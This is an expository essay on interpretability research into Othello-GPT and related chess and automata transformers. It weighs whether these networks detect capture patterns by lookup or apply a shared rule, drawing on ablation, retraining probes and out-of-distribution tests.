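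The average cosine similarity between Classic and Iago directions was 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. After a suitable rotation it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The researchers then estimated a single rotation for all activations. When they applied it at any layer except the last while the network was reading a Classic game, the network predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly.

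The rotation shows that the two boards have the same structure, but not that the same neurons read them. A neuron that detects an opposing disc on D3 in Classic would hardly respond to the nearly perpendicular signal in Iago. The network might have neurons that read both signals, or a separate set of capture detectors for each language.

The mixed networks also have a component that indicates which game is in progress. Classic and NoMidFlip boards are identical until a move traps at least three discs in a line, and many sequences remain legal in both games after that. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's selection of a game from fourth-layer neurons, through one fifth-layer attention head, to fifth-layer neurons. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, Classic moves received 48 per cent of the probability before any intervention. Pushing the component towards Classic raised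 that share to 68 per cent, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered the share to 1 per cent. The same kind of push on another fifth-layer head made no difference.

One small edit here changes predictions all over the board, much as an edit to a shared procedure would. But Classic and NoMidFlip have the same legality rule, and their legal moves differ only because the flips leave different discs on the board. A single list of 1,036 capture patterns would work for both games, given the right board.

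DelFlank has its own legality rule. In the network that learned it alongside Classic, pushing was effective earlier, in the second and third layers. But a component that switches between two rules could equally well switch between two lookups. The experiments therefore support a shared board representation but leave open whether the network also has a shared capture check. The researchers trained each network only once. The mixed networks learned both games together, so the experiments did not test how a network that already plays Othello would learn a new rule.

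### Testing a network by retraining it

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a finished network by retraining it, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers when the examples leave several possible. In their main example, a transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. When they retrained it to predict gravitational force, its answers followed a different, nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems.

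For Othello, they assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained the network on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises from the board, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label, while sequences that lead to different boards should often get different labels. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

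| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Distinguishes different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning to play Othello didn't help the network and made it worse at distinguishing boards, although its top predicted move in ordinary games was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on task-specific heuristics and don't use the board when they learn a new task.

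That conclusion seems too strong for Othello. In the same paper, training on Othello clearly helped with less artificial tasks. For example, the network reached 95.6 per cent accuracy at telling which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4 without the earlier training. Random labels are an unusually harsh test because two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common, while a network that represents a board square by square will tend to treat similar boards alike. The scores also depend on how much retraining the network gets. With 500 examples instead of 100, the Othello-trained transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.624 to 0.853, while its score for treating the same board alike fell from 0.703 to 0.578. So the probe measures the network together with a particular way of retraining it, and the half-board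 experiment would have the same limitation.

Vafa and colleagues also found that retrained networks tend to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. When they retrained Mamba, a non-transformer model, to output whole boards, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Either a lookup or a scan could lead to this, since both end with the set of legal moves. But the finding suggests that the two-disc rule could be hard to learn through retraining. Under ordinary rules, a one-disc capture and a three-disc capture both make a move legal. If the last layers keep only the legality, retraining has to change earlier layers to tell the two captures apart.

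### When the effects of a change mislead

Damage tests are hard to interpret if the network has a backup. Suppose Othello-GPT has both a complete set of pattern detectors and a scan, which the 2024 team couldn't rule out. Removing either one might have almost no effect because the other would still find the captures. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main circuit first and then looking for components that become important only afterward. In Othello-GPT, researchers could switch off every known detector for a group of captures and then search for whatever still leads the network to predict those moves as legal. If the same remaining component served many squares, it would be a good candidate for a shared step.

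A move can also keep much of its probability when there is no backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair in language models often comes from a counterweight, a component that was already opposing the signal before anyone removed it. They describe the response of a component $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose of the intervention and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. The sign of the slope determines whether the component opposes the signal or reinforces it. In four language models, 68 of the 81 directions they examined followed this law.

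The last-layer neurons that suppress legal moves in Othello-GPT are probably a counterweight. If a detector for E3 stops firing, these neurons may suppress E3 less, which would partly restore its probability. This could account for some of the probability that moves kept in Singh and colleagues' ablations. Researchers could test this by weakening a detector in steps, such as by a quarter and then a half, and also by strengthening it. A counterweight should respond in proportion to every change, including an increase, while a backup that works only after a failure should do little until the detector is almost off.

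Othello-GPT may need a separate copy of any capture check for each square. Damage to one copy would then affect a single square, and the two-disc rule would not carry over from dark squares to light ones. I think it would be correct to conclude from these tests that the model has no shared procedure, because sixty-four copies that researchers must damage, correct and retrain one at a time are not one component, however similar they look.

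Language models may also store one rule in several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule mainly to early layers, and concrete instances more to middle layers. An editing method that changes both sets of layers improved models' understanding of the edited rule by an average of 50 percentage points over the best earlier method, and their application of the rule to instances by 14 points. So an edit can fail to generalize because it changed only one form of the rule, even if that form covers many cases.

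Finally, training may never have required the network to separate the things we want to edit. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) describes an Othello variant in which a disc's square always determines its colour. A network can predict moves in this game without representing colour separately, and every attempt to edit a disc's colour failed. The number of trapped discs could pose a similar problem in ordinary Othello, because it never affects whether a move is legal. Some of Othello-GPT's neurons respond to several capture patterns for the same move, and if these include both one-disc and longer captures, switching the neuron off would remove both. The figure of 336 detectors to silence applies only to a strict lookup, whereas the two-disc rule in Othello-GPT might require splitting neurons that treat short and long captures alike.

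## Which predictions about new positions depend on the answer?

If the network and the capture rule stay the same and only the positions are new, a network that uses a complete lookup of exact detectors will handle them as well as one that follows the rule, because every eight-by-eight board consists of the same rays, even a board that no game could produce.

### Two kinds of coverage

A lookup that "covers every legal configuration" can mean two things. A network has pattern coverage if it detects every capture pattern exactly, whatever the rest of the board contains, and play coverage if it finds the right moves in every reachable position. Pattern coverage guarantees play coverage, but a network with only play coverage may depend on regularities that hold only in games.

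The centre squares, for example, are never empty in a game, so if D4 isn't mine, it must be theirs. A detector for a capture that runs through D4 could check for "not mine" instead of "theirs" and never make a mistake in a game. But on a board where D4 is empty, it would count D4 as an opposing disc and accept an illegal move. Of the 960 patterns that can come up in games, 256 include a centre square among the trapped discs or at the far end, so their detectors could all use a similar shortcut.

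Training on games can't favour the exact check over the shortcut, because the two give the same answer in every game. A network that scans each ray could use the shortcut too. So a network that fails on an unreachable board may have only play coverage, but the failure doesn't show that it uses a lookup.

### Rare captures

Some patterns are rare even in ordinary play. For example, the 36 that trap six discs need a line that is full except for the square being played. If every pattern has its own detector, each detector has to learn from examples of its own pattern, so we expect any gaps to be among the rarest patterns. A shared component can learn from common captures and apply the same step to rare ones.

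Even rare patterns appear many times in a large enough set of games. Twenty million games of about 60 moves contain 1.2 billion positions, so a pattern found on one board in a million would occur about 1,200 times. It would occur only about seven times in the roughly 110,000 championship games that Li and colleagues used for their other network, so gaps are much more likely in that network.

Some kinds of sharing would not help. In an unrolled scan, the last check on a ray is used only for the longest capture, so it is trained on no more examples than a separate detector would be. To handle a six-disc capture that never occurred in training, a network would need a component that also works on other rays.

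Researchers could test for such a component by removing from the training data every game that contains one chosen pattern, such as six trapped discs to the right of A1. They would then test the network on positions where only that pattern makes A1 legal. A network with a separate detector for each pattern should reject the move, while one that uses the same check along all four edges should accept it.

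Li and colleagues left a quarter of the game tree out of training by withholding one of the four possible opening moves. The four openings are reflections or rotations of one another, so very probably every capture pattern that occurs after the missing one also occurs after the other three. If so, the network had already seen every pattern in the new test sequences, and we would expect it to succeed with either a lookup of capture patterns or a shared procedure.

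### Legal games that nobody plays

A network may lack even play coverage if its training games are too much alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested both of Li and colleagues' networks, the one trained on random games and the one trained on championship games. They let each network choose moves but sometimes replaced its choice with another legal move at random. The table shows the percentage of games that stayed valid throughout:

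| Chance of replacing each move | Championship network | Random-game network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 99 |
| 10% | 5 | 97 |
| 25% | 1 | 97 |
| 50% | 1 | 99 |

If each move has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, more than half of all 60-move games will contain no replacement. So a single replacement was usually enough to make the championship network play an illegal move. The replacement moves were all legal, so every position the network faced before its first illegal move was reachable. Its perfect record without replacements depended on the games being like those it had learned from.

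The failure may come from how the network tracks the board rather than how it finds captures. Vafa and colleagues also compared pairs of openings that lead to the same board and checked whether each network allowed the same continuations after both. The random-game network scored 0.98 out of 1, and the championship network scored 0.00. The test is strict, since one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure, but such a low score suggests that the championship network doesn't track the board reliably.

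The small number of championship games may be part of the cause, but chess experiments suggest that adding games doesn't solve the problem. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks on random, human and chess-engine games. The networks with the largest training sets predicted legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary test games.

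Balogh and Jelasity then had the networks play Black against a program that made only legal moves, each time choosing the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The program forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a network trained on ten million random games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in between 38 and 39 per cent of games that began with ten moves from its training data, and in 86 per cent of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

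If each of the network's moves had an independent 99.75 per cent chance of being legal, about 17 per cent of games would contain an illegal move within 75 turns. That is far below 97 per cent, so the search must have found positions where the network was much less reliable than usual. The researchers suspect that networks trained on human games seem reliable because their moves tend to return the game to familiar positions.

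They also chose moves that made a probe misread the board. For the networks with the most training data, most of the illegal moves that followed were illegal on the probe's board too, so a wrong board doesn't explain those moves. Either the network misused a correct board or it wasn't using the board that the probe found. The second explanation is less likely for Othello-GPT, because changing its board representation changes its predictions.

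Othello-GPT's results in the table above come from a weaker test. Vafa and colleagues also tried replacing moves with the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, and 96 to 99 per cent of the random-game network's games stayed valid. But in chess, that strategy was about as effective as playing at random, and much less effective than searching for illegal replies. Running the same search on Othello-GPT would test its play coverage better.

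### Boards that no game can reach

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so nobody can give it an unreachable board as input. Li and colleagues created such boards by changing one square in the model's board representation. They made the change after the fourth of the eight layers and again after each later one, because the later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board.

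The altered board was reachable in 1,000 cases and unreachable in another 1,000. If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the adjustment, the predictions still matched the original board, and the averages were 2.68 and 2.59 errors.

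Each mistake counts twice in this measure, because an illegal move among the top $N$ always displaces a legal one. So the network made about one mistake per 33 unreachable boards. If it relied heavily on regularities of play, we would expect it to do worse on these boards than on reachable ones, but it did slightly better.

This is limited evidence for pattern coverage, because each altered board differed from a real one by a single square, so most of the lines on it were ordinary. The test also couldn't detect the shortcut for centre squares, because a probe can't learn to recognise an empty D4 from games in which D4 is always occupied. The network also has no token for a move to a centre square, so it can't predict any of the 76 captures that would start there.

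Li and colleagues also used these edits to find which squares affect a prediction. They changed one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the examples they show from the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effects are almost always those that make the move legal. We would expect this if the network detects capture patterns and doesn't use the rest of the board. In the championship network, many other squares matter too, probably because good players consider the whole board when they choose a move.

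Some chess networks take a board as input, so researchers can give them unusual positions directly. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on more than 500 million positions after removing all boards with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens or two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. Pawn promotion can produce such positions in real games, but none were in the training data.

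The network chose a legal move in all 2,000 test positions of the familiar kinds. It did so 96 to 99.6 per cent of the time on the kinds removed from training and on starting positions with the pieces shuffled. It also chose a legal move on 90.2 per cent of a set of invented boards with up to 15 white knights, more than any game could produce.

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the rules of chess in a form it can apply to new combinations of pieces. That may be right, but a lookup could also give these results. An entry such as "a knight on D4 can move to E6 if E6 is empty" applies no matter how many other knights are on the board. Like capture patterns, such local entries also apply to boards that look nothing like the training data.

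In one set of 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, and all four moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to protect its king from attack. Detecting a pin requires checking a whole line of squares, much as detecting a capture in Othello does. The network had a perfect score on the familiar positions, but not on any of the unfamiliar sets.

### A ten-by-ten board

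The capture rule and a lookup for the ordinary board give different answers when the board grows. Counted the same way as before, a ten-by-ten board has 2,256 capture patterns, and the lookup for the smaller board lacks 1,220 of them. If the extra squares form a border around the old board, 800 of the missing patterns are for moves to the 36 new squares. The other 420 start from an old square and end on a new one.

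Designs that share more of the work would cover more of the larger board:

| Design | Patterns covered on a ten-by-ten board |
|---|---|
| A separate detector for each pattern on the old board | 1,036 |
| 48 components, one for each direction and length, that work at any square | 2,116 |
| One step that repeats along any line | 2,256 |

On the larger board, the design with 48 components misses only the 140 patterns that trap seven or eight discs, so it would make far fewer mistakes than a design with a separate detector for each old pattern.

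These figures describe programs that we can run on any board, but a trained transformer like Othello-GPT can't take a game on a larger board as input. For each of the 60 squares in its vocabulary, training has produced a list of 512 numbers that represents the square in the input and a set of weights that scores it as a possible next move. The network has neither for the 36 squares that a 10×10 board adds. A full game on that board would also last up to 96 moves, and the network can take in only 59, as Cao and colleagues note.

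Researchers could extend the network to a larger board by adding words for the new squares, but the numbers representing those words would be arbitrary at first. Even a network with a fully general capture check would fail, because the new squares would have no place in its board representation. So an immediate failure on the larger board would not be evidence of a lookup.

The prediction then has to be about further training. Researchers could train the enlarged network on ten-by-ten games that leave out all captures along certain new lines, then test it on those lines. A component that works on every line should handle the missing captures. If the network failed, it might have separate detectors for different lines, or it might have learned a new border check without changing the old one.

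### Shortcuts with missing entries

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem with longer inputs. They trained transformers to imitate automata, machines with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for changing state after each input. One automaton reads zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It changes state whenever it reads a one, and this rule works for an input of any length.

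A transformer with a few layers can't apply the rule a hundred times in sequence, so it needs a shortcut. Liu and colleagues prove that one always exists. A transformer can combine the effects of neighbouring inputs in pairs, then in fours, and so on, just as a network could combine the squares on a ray. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and for many automata, including the odd-or-even one, that number stays constant.

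They then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best training run was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on the odd-or-even task, accuracy fell when ones became more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates its state one input at a time, remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

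According to the researchers, the transformer counts the ones and then looks up whether that number is odd or even. In training, zeros and ones were equally likely, so more than 99 per cent of the sequences contained between 35 and 65 ones, and the network had very few examples of other totals. A table with 101 entries, one for each total from 0 to 100, would give the right answer for every sequence of 100 inputs.

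If this is right, the network failed on unusual sequences of the usual length because its table had gaps, and on longer sequences because the table didn't extend to them. A lookup of capture patterns can fail in the same two ways, by lacking a rare pattern or by lacking the patterns that occur only on a larger board. A complete table would cause neither failure on a board of fixed size.

Othello's capture check is also less likely to have gaps than the count of ones, because a capture can trap only one to six discs along a line, and every length occurs in ordinary games. Board tracking is harder to cover completely because the state of the board depends on a whole sequence of moves. Errors on new games therefore more plausibly come from unreliable cues for tracking the board than from missing capture detectors.

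None of Balogh and Jelasity's chess training games was longer than 150 moves, and many of their networks suddenly became very unreliable once a test game passed that length. The rules of chess don't change at move 151, so these networks' predictions must depend partly on the number of moves in the input. A standard Othello game can't be longer than the training games, but a game on a ten-by-ten board could be.

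### What perfect scores show

Suppose an evaluator tests a network on 60,000 positions from ordinary games and finds no mistakes. If the positions are independent and the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60{,}000}$, which is below 5 per cent when $p$ is more than about 1 in 20,000. So the evaluator can be fairly confident that the network makes mistakes on fewer than about 1 in 20,000 positions of the same kind.

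The result doesn't even establish play coverage. If a certain six-disc capture is the only thing that makes a move legal on one board in a million, the test has about a 6 per cent chance of including such a board, so the network could lack that pattern and still get a perfect score.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a more extreme example from Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Legal moves are much harder to find by chance in Othello, where Li and colleagues' untrained network nearly always chose an illegal move. But the Connect Four example shows that a high score means little until we know how hard the test positions are.

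An evaluator who can choose the boards can test pattern coverage more thoroughly. For a network that takes boards as input, they could build 1,000 boards for each capture pattern, with that pattern as the move's only capture and the other squares filled at random. This would take about a million boards, plus a similar number of near misses in which one square breaks the line. A perfect score would be good evidence of pattern coverage, because no pattern would be too rare to test and the boards wouldn't share the regularities of real games. For Othello-GPT, the evaluator would have to create the boards by editing activations, so a failure might come from the edit.

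Even then, the scores wouldn't show whether the network uses a complete lookup or a shared procedure. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes language models trained on Othello as learning the game's rules "rather than merely memorizing patterns". This contrast doesn't hold for capture patterns, because a network that memorised all of them could get every legal move right.

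The evaluator also has to know what the network was trained on to learn about its mechanism from scores. A lookup and an implemented rule would both score perfectly if every capture pattern was common in the training games. But if the network accepts a capture of six discs to the right of A1 that never appeared in those games, it must be applying something it learned from other captures.
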